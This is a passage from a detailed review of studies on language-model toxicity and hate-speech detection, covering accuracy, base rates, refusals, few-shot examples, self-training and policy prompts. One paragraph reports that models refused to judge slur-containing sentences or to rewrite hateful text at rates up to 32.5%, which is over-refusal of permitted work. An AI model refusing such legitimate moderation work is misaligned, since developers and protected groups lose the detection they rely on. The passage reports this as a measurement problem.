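The studies differ partly in their share of hard cases. Kumar and colleagues split a five-point scale in the middle, so their sample included comments just above and just below the cutoff. The sensitivity and specificity figures from Bluesky exclude every post on which the human moderators disagreed. With those posts included, the models agreed with Bluesky's decisions on rudeness 84% to 91% of the time, and the human moderators agreed with one another 83% to 92%.

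The toxic posts may also have been unusually blatant. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes how users can report posts and moderators can label them in response. More than 80% of the labels that Chou and colleagues examined arrived at least a day after the post. A mildly rude post that nobody reports may never get a label, so the test mostly compares posts that someone objected to with random ones. The two studies also used different definitions, and one collected ratings while the other collected yes-or-no answers.

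The result for GPT-4o is another reason for doubt. Chou and colleagues included this 2024 OpenAI model as an older type that doesn't reason at length before answering, yet it scored within the same narrow ranges as GPT-5 on clearly rude and clearly harmless posts. If a model only one step beyond GPT-4 can do that, the Bluesky test is probably much easier than the 2023 one, though nobody has run the same models on both.

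Comparing models on the same test is more informative, and it shows slower and less regular progress. On the Reddit posts that Zhang and colleagues collected, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.70, the later GPT-5-mini had 0.67, and GPT-5.4-mini had 0.76.

### When the model gives no answer

Every score above depends on what the researchers did when a model failed to answer. Suppose a test contains 100 toxic posts. The model refuses to judge 20 of them and flags 64 of the other 80. If the researchers leave out the refusals, sensitivity is 64/80, or 80%. If they count a refusal as a flag, it is 84%, and if they count it as a miss, it is 64%.

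Companies that sell access to language models often screen prompts with a content filter, a separate classifier that blocks harmful text. The filter can therefore block a post, such as one containing a threat, before the model receives it. In the Bluesky study, Microsoft's filter blocked between 130 and 138 posts for each of GPT-5, GPT-4o and Grok 4 in the tests of rudeness and intolerance. In the threat test, it blocked 255 for GPT-5 and 324 for GPT-4o. Google's filter blocked one post across all three tests.

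Chou and colleagues counted each blocked post as a "yes", reasoning that the filter was doing the same job as the model. This is reasonable for a platform that would treat a block as a flag, but it means the scores of three of the four proprietary models measure a model and a filter together, while the open-weight scores measure models alone. If most of the 324 blocked posts were threats, the filter made many of the correct detections credited to GPT-4o. The study doesn't report how many of the blocked posts were toxic.

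The same study treated another kind of failure differently, leaving out 60 posts on which gpt-oss-20b ran past a limit of 10,000 tokens before it reached an answer. Of these, 43 were in the rudeness test, about 3% of its posts. The models missed only 2% to 5% of rude posts, so leaving out 3% of the test could noticeably change the result.

Posts for which a model gives no answer are unlikely to be a random sample. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, report that Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs, so its average is based disproportionately on milder sentences. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines a related task, in which nine models were asked to rewrite hateful text in a harmless form. They refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset, and most often on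 HateXplain, where posts name many social groups. These rates may not apply to classification, which is a different request. Still, a detector that gives no answer when a post names certain groups would protect those groups less, and a score that excludes missing answers would not show this.

### Different models, same text

Two models with similar accuracy can classify individual posts differently. Fasching and Lelkes measured this with more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. They built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and, in most cases, a call to exclude or harm the group. Changing only one part at a time let them see how a system's score for the same phrase depended on the group it targeted.

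The study tested four prompted models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and three ready-made services (Perspective and the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral). On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. Among the prompted models, the averages ranged from 0.569 for GPT-4o to 0.797 for Mistral Large.

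Two systems with different average scores may still make the same decisions, because each may have its own threshold. OpenAI's endpoint appeared to flag sentences above about 0.40 and Mistral's above 0.629. But the gap between the highest and lowest averages also varied by target. It was 0.382 for sentences about Christians and 0.526 for sentences about "woke people", and no single adjustment of thresholds would remove differences like these. The prompted models' yes-or-no answers were also inconsistent, because the score at which they changed from no to yes depended on the group.

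The models disagreed most about groups defined by education, interests or social class, and least about those defined by sexual orientation, gender or race. Part of the reason may be that most definitions of hate speech cover the second set of groups but not the first. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately left any definition out of the prompt, so each model had to apply its own. For sentences that combined praise with a racial slur, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores from 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's endpoint gave scores from 0.018 to 0.142. Both sets of scores are consistent with defensible readings of "hate speech", and the scores might have differed less if the prompt had stated which reading the developer wanted.

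Models can disagree widely even when they are given the same definition. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave seven models the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets. GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%. The researchers also varied details that might seem unimportant, such as whether the prompt held one tweet or six and whether it asked for a confidence score. Across all combinations of model and design, the share labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

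Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The median kappa was 0.91 when the same prompt was repeated and 0.76 when the design of the task changed. Agreement with the majority of human raters was only 0.54, so a developer who runs a prompt twice and gets the same answers has learned very little about whether they are right.

The accuracy of a fixed prompt can change when the company updates the model behind it. Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 Reddit communities and asked which comments a moderator would remove. With the same prompts and comments, median sensitivity fell from 63% to 40% between the March and June 2023 versions, while precision rose from 75% to 83%.

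### What happens when toxic posts are rare

Balanced test sets hide the biggest practical problem. In a random sample of Bluesky posts, human annotators judged 2.7% to break the platform's rules, as Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, report. That figure includes sexual and graphic content, so the share of toxic posts is lower still. But suppose that 2.7% of posts are toxic, and that a detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, close to the Bluesky results for rudeness. Out of 10,000 posts:

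- 270 are toxic, and the detector flags 95% of them, about 257.
- 9,730 are harmless, and it wrongly flags 5% of them, about 487.
- It flags about 743 posts in total, and 257/743, or 35%, are toxic.

On a balanced test the same detector would have a precision of 95%. In general, if p is the base rate,

precision = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

When p is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, so specificity affects precision far more than sensitivity does. Catching every toxic post while specificity stayed at 95% would raise precision only to 36%. Raising specificity to 99% instead would give 72%, and a precision of 90% would require a specificity of 99.7%. The difference between specificities of 91% and 96% in the rudeness results is therefore more important than it looks. At a base rate of 2.7%, they produce about 876 and 389 false flags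 per 10,000 posts, respectively.

Kumar and colleagues saw this happen on live data. On balanced sets of old Reddit comments, GPT-3.5 predicted which comments moderators would remove with a precision of 83%. On new comments collected over several weeks in late 2023, when moderators were removing about 2% on average, precision fell to 6.2%. The balanced results imply that the model flagged about 9% of the comments that moderators had kept. With that false-alarm rate, a 2% base rate and the 29% sensitivity measured on the live comments, the formula gives a precision of about 6%, which accounts for almost all of the drop.

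The true precision was probably higher than 6.2%, because moderators don't see everything. On one large news forum, Kumar and colleagues reviewed the comments that GPT-3.5 had flagged but moderators had left up, and agreed with the model on 48% of them.

More recent models still flag too many comments in realistic data. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.25 million news comments and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a 5% sample of them. Crowd raters had judged 7.6% of the full set toxic, and the prompt contained the question and definitions they had used. Haiku flagged 22% of the comments and Sonnet 27%. Even if the models caught every toxic comment, precision would be at most about 35% for Haiku and 28% for Sonnet.

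Words that address another person, such as "you", caused many of the false alarms. Haiku flagged 12% of harmless comments with no such words and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku called one comment toxic when it recommended that "you" read an article, but not when it recommended that "they" read it. Replies address other people more often than opening comments do, so this bias made discussions appear to become more toxic as they went on, which the human labels did not show.

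A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but the model still confuses toxic and non-toxic comments. Yue also had Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100, then flagged the highest-rated ones until the number flagged matched the number the raters had called toxic. These flags agreed with the raters' labels at a kappa of 0.31, which implies that only about 36% of the flagged comments were toxic and that Haiku caught about 36% of the toxic ones. Most comments had only four raters, so some of these errors reflect noisy labels.

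Accuracy differed greatly between models on the Reddit posts labelled by Zhang and colleagues, 14.6% of which were toxic. GPT-5-mini caught 98% of the toxic posts, but only half of the posts it flagged were toxic. GPT-5.4-mini caught 79% with a precision of 73%. Its specificity was therefore about 95%, so if only 2.7% of posts were toxic, its precision would drop to about 30%. Such a detector could still help choose which posts a human moderator should read first, because toxic posts would be much more common among the flagged posts than among all posts. But automatically deleting the flagged posts would remove more harmless posts than toxic ones.

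### Which models the evidence covers

Published tests of this task do not yet cover the flagship models that the leading companies released in autumn 2026. The newest models with published zero-shot results are Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which Yue tested in an October 2026 paper. Majumdar and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 in September. The most detailed breakdown by category, from Bluesky, covers models from 2024 and 2025.

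Some recent papers test much older models. *SarcasTraps* (2026), an October study of sarcastic hate speech in Turkish, evaluates GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. In November, Zubair and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 had a zero-shot accuracy of 72% on Roman Urdu comments. Current models might do better on both tasks, but GPT-5-mini's low score and Haiku 5.5's false alarms are reasons to test this rather than assume it.

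## How much do labelled examples help?

A developer whose zero-shot detector makes too many mistakes can label some texts to improve it. Putting the labelled texts in the prompt is easy, but the results are erratic. In one study, eight examples raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 17 percentage points on one dataset and lowered it by about 2 on another. Training a model on the labels is more reliable once there are a few hundred of them, but prompting can remain competitive with many more labels than that. On one set of fairly easy comments, a classifier trained on 4,000 labels did no better than a prompt with 128 examples.

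### What each method costs

Suppose the developer has 500 labelled comments. The simplest option is to put the same 16 in every prompt. The model must then process these examples along with each new comment. If the instruction takes 60 tokens, the comment 40 and each labelled example 45, the prompt grows from 100 tokens to 820. With 128 examples it grows to 5,860 tokens, almost 60 times as many as the zero-shot prompt. Software can store the model's calculations for the part of the prompt that never changes, which avoids much of the extra computation.

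Another option, which Prabhumoye and colleagues used, is to search the 500 comments for those most like each new comment and show the model only those. One measure of likeness turns each text into a single vector and compares the directions of the vectors. Another, BM25, looks for shared wording and gives rare wording more weight. In tests on the titles of YouTube videos, Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, got their best results from BERTScore recall, which compares texts token by token:

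score(new text, example) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(qᵢ, dⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector for the i-th token of the new text, dⱼ is the vector for the j-th token of the example, and cos is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The formula pairs each token of the new text with its closest match in the example and adds up the similarities. Bonagiri and colleagues chose the examples as a set, so that one could match the insult in a text and another could match its topic. Retrieval adds a search for every comment, and because the examples change between comments, software can reuse less of the prompt.

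Training uses the 500 labels once. After that, the detector takes only the comment as input, and it can be a small model such as BERT, so each decision takes little compute. The compute saving is smaller if the trained model is large or has to generate explanations for its answers.

### Examples in the prompt

In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) retrieved up to six similar examples for each text. Their dataset, TRuST, combines texts from five earlier collections, including HateXplain. Six students relabelled 11,498 of them under one definition of toxicity, which covers hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. Without examples, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1 all had an F1 between 0.76 and 0.78 on 982 test texts. Examples improved toxicity detection only for GPT-4o, which needed at least three to beat its zero-shot score.

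Examples were more useful for identifying the social group that a text targeted, a task with 24 possible answers. They helped all four models, and a single example raised the smaller Llama's score from 0.48 to 0.64. The models were probably able to recognise toxicity without examples, but less able to predict how these annotators applied the 24 categories, such as when they chose "Chinese" over "Asian".

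Bonagiri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models with eight retrieved examples and compared them with two older methods for learning from few labels. A prototypical network averages the vectors of the labelled examples in each class and assigns a new text to the class with the nearest average. A matching network compares the new text with the individual examples. The table gives accuracy, with ranges covering three ways of retrieving examples:

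| Dataset | Model | No examples | Eight examples | Older methods, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | GPT-4o-mini | 75.2–75.4% | 72.7–73.5% | 61.0% and 62.9% |
| Jigsaw | GPT-3.5 | 65.2–65.8% | 69.7–72.2% | 61.0% and 62.9% |
| Measuring Hate Speech | GPT-4o-mini | 77.1% | 94.0–94.4% | 87.4% and 89.0% |
| Measuring Hate Speech | GPT-3.5 | 91.6% | 90.9–92.4% | 87.4% and 89.0% |

With examples, both language models beat the older methods on both datasets. The only very large gain was GPT-4o-mini's on one dataset, where without examples it had done far worse than GPT-3.5, an older model, and also worse than the older methods. This suggests that the examples corrected a misunderstanding about what to flag more than they taught the model to recognise hate speech. In the study's zero-shot prompt for YouTube videos, the model had to choose between "harmful" and "harmless" without definitions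 of either term. If the hate speech prompt was similarly bare, the model could easily have misunderstood what to flag.

Two inconsistencies in the paper limit the conclusions these figures support. A summary table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Jigsaw as 71.5% without examples and 88.5% with them, a large gain, whereas the detailed results show a small loss. The detailed results are more likely to be right, because the paper's text repeats their top score of 75.37%. The paper also describes Measuring Hate Speech as 6,954 Twitter posts in three categories, which does not match the dataset that Kennedy and colleagues built, so the 94% result is not comparable with other scores on that dataset.

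On YouTube titles, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 69% with no examples to 78.2% with eight, but did not rise further with 14 (78.1%). Many of those videos counted as harmful because they were clickbait or promoted gambling, so this result is weak evidence about toxicity detection.

### How much the choice of examples matters

A developer who picks examples at random takes a considerable risk. Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025), in *SMARTER*, gave four models 16 random examples per class, repeated the draw three times and recorded how much the scores changed. On HateXplain, the models had to separate hateful, offensive and normal posts. On Latent Hate, a dataset of covert hate speech from Twitter, they had to separate explicit hate, implicit hate and harmless tweets. A third task, Implicit Hate, sorted some of the implicitly hateful tweets into six types, such as irony and threats. The table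 gives macro-F1 without examples, then the average with examples, with the lowest and highest of the three draws in brackets:

| Model | HateXplain | Latent Hate | Implicit Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 → 0.29 (0.22–0.42) | 0.54 → 0.25 (0.17–0.34) | 0.42 → 0.15 (0.14–0.16) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 → 0.52 (0.47–0.60) | 0.60 → 0.63 (0.58–0.67) | 0.57 → 0.38 (0.30–0.51) |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.56 → 0.62 (0.61–0.63) | 0.51 → 0.60 (0.54–0.65) | 0.58 → 0.40 (0.29–0.51) |
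| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.54 → 0.55 (0.52–0.59) | 0.47 → 0.57 (0.54–0.60) | 0.49 → 0.48 (0.44–0.51) |

Examples lowered the average score in seven of the 12 cases. On HateXplain, GPT-4.1 scored 0.55 zero-shot, 0.60 with one set of examples and 0.47 with another. A researcher who tried only one of these sets could have concluded either that examples help or that they do harm, depending on the set.

GPT-4o-mini's scores are so low that something more basic probably went wrong. The test sets had equal numbers of posts in each class, so random guessing among three labels would score about 0.33. Giving every post the same label would score 0.17, which is what GPT-4o-mini got on Latent Hate with its worst draw of examples. The model may have stopped following the instruction because the prompts held so many examples, 48 for the three-label tasks and 96 for the six-label task. Bonagiri and colleagues used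 the same model with eight retrieved examples and only two labels, and did not see a similar failure.

Retrieving examples similar to the comment being classified doesn't always work better than choosing them at random. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, tried both on TextDetox, a cleaned-up and balanced selection of Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 0.971 with either 128 random examples or 64 similar ones, both split evenly between toxic and non-toxic. It did much worse with the most similar examples regardless of class, probably because a comment's closest neighbours often share one label, which the model then repeats.

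On YouTube titles, however, Bonagiri and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Mistral 7B were generally more accurate when examples were selected without regard to class balance. The best order and number of examples also varied by model. The two GPT models did better when the example most similar to the text being classified came last, next to that text, while Llama 2 and Mistral did better with the original order. On TextDetox, Mistral and Qwen2 did best with eight random examples, while Llama did best with 128.

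Examples should also come from the platform where the detector will be used. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama on 3,000 posts from the social network Mastodon, counting toxicity, spam and negative sentiment all as harmful. With 48 examples from public datasets in the prompt, its F1 was 0.795 on the Mastodon posts, compared with 0.887 on test texts from those datasets. Examples from Mastodon, each with a short reason for its label, raised the F1 on Mastodon posts to 0.875.

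Since no rule for choosing examples works for every model, a developer has to compare several prompts on labelled texts that appear in none of them. The standard error of an accuracy a, measured on n texts, is √(a(1 − a)/n), so at 80% accuracy it is 4 percentage points with 100 texts and 2 points with 400. A hundred spare labels are enough to detect a collapse like GPT-4o-mini's, but too few to choose reliably between two prompts that differ by a few points.

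### One example as a personal filter

Some users want a filter to block content that others are happy to see. Zhang and colleagues tried to meet such requests by adding a few of the user's own examples to Llama's prompt. The basic prompt contained up to 128 labelled text messages and film reviews, with spam and negative reviews counted as harmful. They treated toxic comments as a new category that a user wanted to block.

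When the basic prompt was short, adding one or two toxic examples greatly improved blocking. With a long basic prompt, the filter blocked more than 98% of toxic comments with no toxic examples. Llama evidently already grouped abuse with other harmful text, so a success rate near 100% is weak evidence that it learned a new category from one example. F1 on spam and reviews stayed stable, so the filter was not simply blocking everything.

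Unblocking is a better test because the user's wishes conflict with what the model would otherwise do. Zhang and colleagues added toxic comments labelled as harmless to the prompt to show that the user did not mind them. One or two of these examples worked when the basic prompt was short, but they had less effect as the number of other examples in the prompt grew. Four or more worked reliably. Adding a definition under which toxicity counted as harmless made unblocking even easier.

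A user may also want to block texts that resemble one particular message. Zhang and colleagues made altered copies of 100 harmful texts from each dataset by randomly editing their words. Without the original or any copy in the prompt, Llama blocked between 93% and 97% of the altered toxic texts, depending on how heavily they had been edited. Adding one altered copy to the prompt raised this to over 99%. For spam, adding more copies sometimes lowered the success rate, which fell below 90% with four of the most heavily edited copies.

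### Training on 2 to 1,000 labels

When labels are scarce, unlabelled text can make up for some of the shortage. Song, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *U-GIFT*, trained classifiers on between 2 and 1,000 labelled texts and supplemented them with 10,000 unlabelled ones. Their method, called self-training, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a small language model, such as BERT or the similar RoBERTa, on the labelled texts.
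2. Draw 1,000 unlabelled texts and run the model on each one 30 times, with a different random part of the network switched off each time.
3. Give each text the label that the model chose most often.
4. Keep the 500 texts with the lowest uncertainty, train on them and their new labels, and repeat the process.

The uncertainty of a text is

U = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

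where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction is split between the labels. Suppose half the runs give a toxicity probability of 0.9 and half give 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693, and each single prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so U is 0.368. If every run gives 0.5, U is zero. The measure therefore filters out texts on which the runs disagree, but it can let through a text that the model consistently finds a toss-up.

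The next table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa with this method and with a standard supervised method that uses only the labelled texts. Each test set had 400 texts, half of them toxic.

| Labelled texts | Jigsaw, supervised | Jigsaw, self-training | HateXplain, supervised | HateXplain, self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.6% | 52.4% | 55.6% | 56.3% |
| 5 | 69.4% | 73.6% | 46.1% | 55.5% |
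| 10 | 79.6% | 85.4% | 59.1% | 58.3% |
| 20 | 85.2% | 88.2% | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 50 | 89.6% | 91.8% | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| 100 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 75.5% | 75.8% |
| 500 | 94.0% | 93.9% | 82.9% | 76.9% |
| 1,000 | 94.4% | 94.3% | 84.4% | 80.5% |

The number of labels needed depends heavily on the dataset. Twenty labels were enough for 88% accuracy on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, but 1,000 were not enough to reach that level on HateXplain. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the posts, because Wikipedia comments tend to be longer and keep to a topic, while HateXplain's posts are short and full of slang.

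Self-training helped most on Jigsaw with 50 labels or fewer. On HateXplain, it scored 6 points below the supervised method at 500 labels. With that many labels, errors in the model's own labels may outweigh the benefit of the extra text.

A larger model was not better at learning from few labels. Song and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2, which has 7 billion weights, far more than RoBERTa. It reached 53% with 20 labels and 76% with 100, then caught up with RoBERTa at 1,000 labels, reaching 93%. Self-training raised the 100-label result to 89%.

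A random collection of unlabelled text will contain few toxic posts. Song and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a balanced set of ten labelled examples from Jigsaw and varied the proportion of toxic texts in the unlabelled data. Self-training raised accuracy by 9.3 points when a third of the unlabelled texts were toxic, 5.8 when about 1% were and 4.3 when none were. The choice of labelled examples also matters, because each run began with a new draw of ten and accuracy before self-training ranged from 75.9% to 81.0%. The test sets were always balanced, so we cannot tell from these results how many false alarms to expect on a real platform.

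### Training on text that a model wrote

A language model can also add to a small labelled set by writing more training material. Nghiem and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and a 3-billion-parameter version of T5 explain why each post deserved its correct label, and also write an explanation arguing for each wrong label. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train the models to make the correct explanation more probable relative to a wrong one. With three possible labels, each post gives two pairs of correct and wrong explanations, so 100 labelled posts produce 200 pairs without further human labelling.

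This step accounted for much of the gain. After ordinary training on 256 posts per class, Llama's macro-F1 on HateXplain was 0.58, and training on the pairs raised it to 0.64. Training on all of the roughly 12,000 posts, without explanations, gave 0.72. Both models had already trained on HateCOT, a large compilation of offensive posts with labels, definitions and explanations, so a developer who starts from an ordinary model should not expect the same scores from 256 labels per class.

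In *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), Ahmed, Qin and Huang of Meta trained a detector of misleading advertisements without any real examples of them. One model summarises the advertisement and the web page it links to, and another judges from the summaries whether the page delivers what the advertisement promises. A third model took honest advertisements and rewrote their summaries to introduce deceptive claims. The researchers trained the judging model on these, then trained the summarising model to write summaries that led to correct decisions.

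After three rounds, the system had an F1 of 0.936 for misleading advertisements, almost the same as the 0.937 of a version also trained on real violations. The match is less impressive because a high F1 was easy to reach on this test set. The study's precision and recall figures imply that about 77% of the test set, weighted to reflect real traffic, was misleading, so flagging everything would score 0.871. An untrained model with a prompt scored 0.918. The F1 for honest advertisements is more informative. It was 0.782 without real violations and 0.793 with them, both well above the untrained model's 0.641.

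The method needs fewer examples of violations, but not necessarily fewer labels. The full training set had about 120,000 advertisements. A larger model labelled most of them, and just over half of the advertisements were honest. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works for toxicity. It would require a model to write convincing abuse, including the indirect kinds that detectors tend to miss, and some models might refuse.

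### When training overtakes prompting

Three of these studies tested trained and prompted models on the same texts. The table below shows macro-F1 for the tasks of Nghiem and colleagues and ordinary F1 for the other two studies. For Nghiem and colleagues, the trained model is Llama with their full method. The prompted score is the best average any model achieved, with or without examples.

| Test | Labels used for training | Trained model | Best prompted model |
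|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 384 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| HateXplain | 768 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Latent Hate | 384 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Latent Hate | 768 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Implicit Hate | about 1,200 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| TextDetox | 4,000 | 0.969 | 0.971 |
| TRuST | about 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

For the first three tasks, the crossover comes between about 400 and 1,200 labels and depends on the additional training described above. With ordinary training on 768 HateXplain posts, Llama scored 0.58, below the 0.62 that GPT-5-chat averaged with 48 examples in its prompt. He and colleagues' learned prompts were similarly unreliable with 500 texts.

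Training on thousands of labelled examples gave no clear advantage on TextDetox or TRuST. BERT and the prompted Llama were both close to perfect on TextDetox, which left little room for training to help. On TRuST, the fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 79% accuracy, only one point, or about ten texts, above OpenAI's o4-mini, which was given no examples. Atil and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuned models consistently outperform prompting. Noisy labels may also have limited every model's accuracy, because the students who labelled TRuST often disagreed about what was toxic.

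More labels can fail to help when their class balance differs from the test's. On Latent Hate, Llama scored 0.69 after training on 256 posts per class, but only 0.62 after training on the full set of more than 11,000. The two versions also differed in other ways, including whether they learned to write explanations. But the full set contains far more harmless tweets than explicitly hateful ones, while the test had equal numbers of each, and a model trained on the full set would tend to predict the rarer labels too seldom. On a live platform, where most posts are harmless, training on the balanced set could instead cause more false alarms.

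The newest prompted model in these comparisons is GPT-5-chat, which Nghiem and colleagues used in September 2025. If later models make fewer errors without labelled examples, a developer will have to label more texts before a trained classifier becomes more accurate than a prompted model. A small trained classifier may still be the better choice for a platform with millions of posts a day, because each decision costs much less.

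## Can a written policy replace labelled examples?

A developer can write down what counts as toxic and put those rules in the prompt instead of labelling more comments. In a realistic test on social media posts, the best model did as well with a detailed policy as with about 100 examples, at much lower cost. But it flagged almost as many posts wrongly as correctly, and in other studies longer definitions made no difference or worsened results.

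### Rules instead of training data

A trained classifier is never given the rules it enforces and has to infer them from similarities among the texts labelled unsafe and their differences from the safe ones, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Suppose a platform bans all personal insults and then decides to allow insults aimed at politicians. Its training data will contain many such insults labelled toxic, so someone must find and relabel them, then retrain the classifier. With a prompted model, the platform can instead add a sentence to the policy.

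Real policies are much longer than a sentence. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. The question is whether a model can apply that much text reliably.

### A test on Bluesky posts

Majumdar and colleagues built ModerationBench from four sets of 1,000 Bluesky posts. Two of the researchers labelled each post using Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled their disagreements.

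| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from all posts | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts by verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities | 0% |

This is only partly a test of toxicity detection. Many posts include images, and six of the nine labels concern sexual content, nudity, gore or self-harm. The other three labels are "rude", "intolerant" and "threatening". The scores below cover all nine together.

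The researchers divided the policy into three layers. The first defines each label in a sentence. The second, the rationale, is Bluesky's community guidelines. The third details what each label covers and exempts. Bluesky does not publish its human moderators' rules, so the researchers pieced this third layer together from the company's transparency report and the documentation for Hive, the commercial image classifier it uses.

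With all three layers in the prompt, the results on random posts were:

| System | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Flagging every post would score only about 0.05 here, because so few posts are unsafe. All the systems scored far higher, but their scores depend on very few unsafe posts. There were probably only 24, since every sensitivity in the table is a multiple of 1/24 and the paper's appendix gives the unsafe share as 2.4%. If so, Gemini caught 16 of them and wrongly flagged 13 harmless posts, while GPT-5.6 caught 14 and wrongly flagged 31, so the two models differed mainly in their false alarms. With 24 posts, a sensitivity of 0.67 has a standard error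 of almost 10 percentage points, so the small differences in sensitivity could be due to chance.

The comparison with Bluesky's system probably makes the models look better than they are, because the researchers labelled the posts using the same definitions they gave the models, whereas Bluesky's moderators depend partly on users' reports.

All four models scored 0.92 on moderated posts, only slightly above the 0.91 that flagging everything would score. The near-moderated posts were a better test because flagging everything would score only 0.51, while the models scored between 0.77 and 0.83. None of the four flagged any post in the safe set.

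### Why detailed rules reduced false alarms

When the prompt contained only the one-sentence definitions, the models flagged far more random posts than the human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. The rationale had a smaller and less consistent effect.

The rules help explain this. The short definition of "rude" covers crude language and disrespectful comments that have no constructive purpose. A model that applies it literally would flag a post that swears about a late train. The detailed rules allow crude language that expresses exasperation or excitement without attacking a person or group, as well as harsh comments that contain real criticism. The rules on threats also exempt hyperbole and dark humour. For the three toxicity labels, the third layer consists mostly of exceptions, so a model that follows it will flag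 fewer posts.

Adding detail to the prompt changed few decisions. Gemma 4 gave the same result at every level of detail for 95% of the random posts, and Qwen3.5 did so for 96%. But each model stopped flagging 1–2% of posts when the prompt gave more guidance, which is enough to change precision a lot because fewer than 3% of posts are unsafe.

Even the full policy left room for interpretation. When a post endorsed punching Nazis, Gemma 4 labelled it a threat and Qwen3.5 allowed it as political opinion. The policy contained a rule supporting each decision. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in such disagreements, and their agreement was only fair (kappa = 0.27).

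The human annotators also needed more than Bluesky's published definitions. They first labelled 100 posts as a trial, discussed their disagreements, and wrote extra rules for borderline posts. A developer writing a policy could do the same, which would require some labelled examples but far fewer than training a classifier.

### Past decisions in the prompt

Majumdar and colleagues compared the full policy with prompts that contained the short definitions and Bluesky's past decisions. These prompts included ten moderated posts for each of the nine labels and ten safe posts. The researchers chose the moderated posts at random, by how typical they were of their label, or by their similarity to the post under review.

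Typical examples worked best. With them, Gemini's F1 on random posts was 0.59, compared with 0.60 with the full policy. If the test did include 24 unsafe posts, the difference is one extra false alarm. GPT-5.6 scored 0.42 with examples and 0.41 with the policy, while Gemma scored 0.47 and 0.52.

Similar examples did the most harm. Across ten models, the false-alarm rate on random posts was 13.6% with typical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with similar ones. In many of the extra false alarms, the models labelled harmless posts as rude. The prompts contained nine times as many moderated posts as safe ones, so a harmless post with some swearing would appear alongside many similar posts that Bluesky had labelled. Some of those labels were probably wrong, since the annotators judged about one in six of the moderated posts safe.

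The comparison is harder to interpret for open-weight models. The examples took up so much space that the researchers split them into three prompts, covering sexual, graphic and hostile content, and counted a post as unsafe if any of the three led to a flag. This gave the models three chances to flag each post, rightly or wrongly, which may partly explain why Gemma's sensitivity rose from 0.67 to 0.92 with examples while its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31. The prompts with examples also left out the detailed rules, so the study can't show whether rules and examples together would work better than either alone.

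The difference in cost is much clearer. Judging all 4,000 posts with the full policy cost $41 with Gemini and $63 with GPT-5.6. With typical examples, it cost $113 and $2,001, respectively. Gemma took more than six times as long per post with the examples, mainly because they included images. Text-only examples would cost less.

Even the cheaper method, Gemini with the full policy, would cost roughly $38,000 a day to run on every Bluesky post, at about one cent per post. Bluesky users published about 1.14 billion posts in the ten months the researchers monitored, or 3.7 million a day. Open-weight models avoid these fees, although the platform must pay for its own hardware.

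### When a longer definition doesn't help

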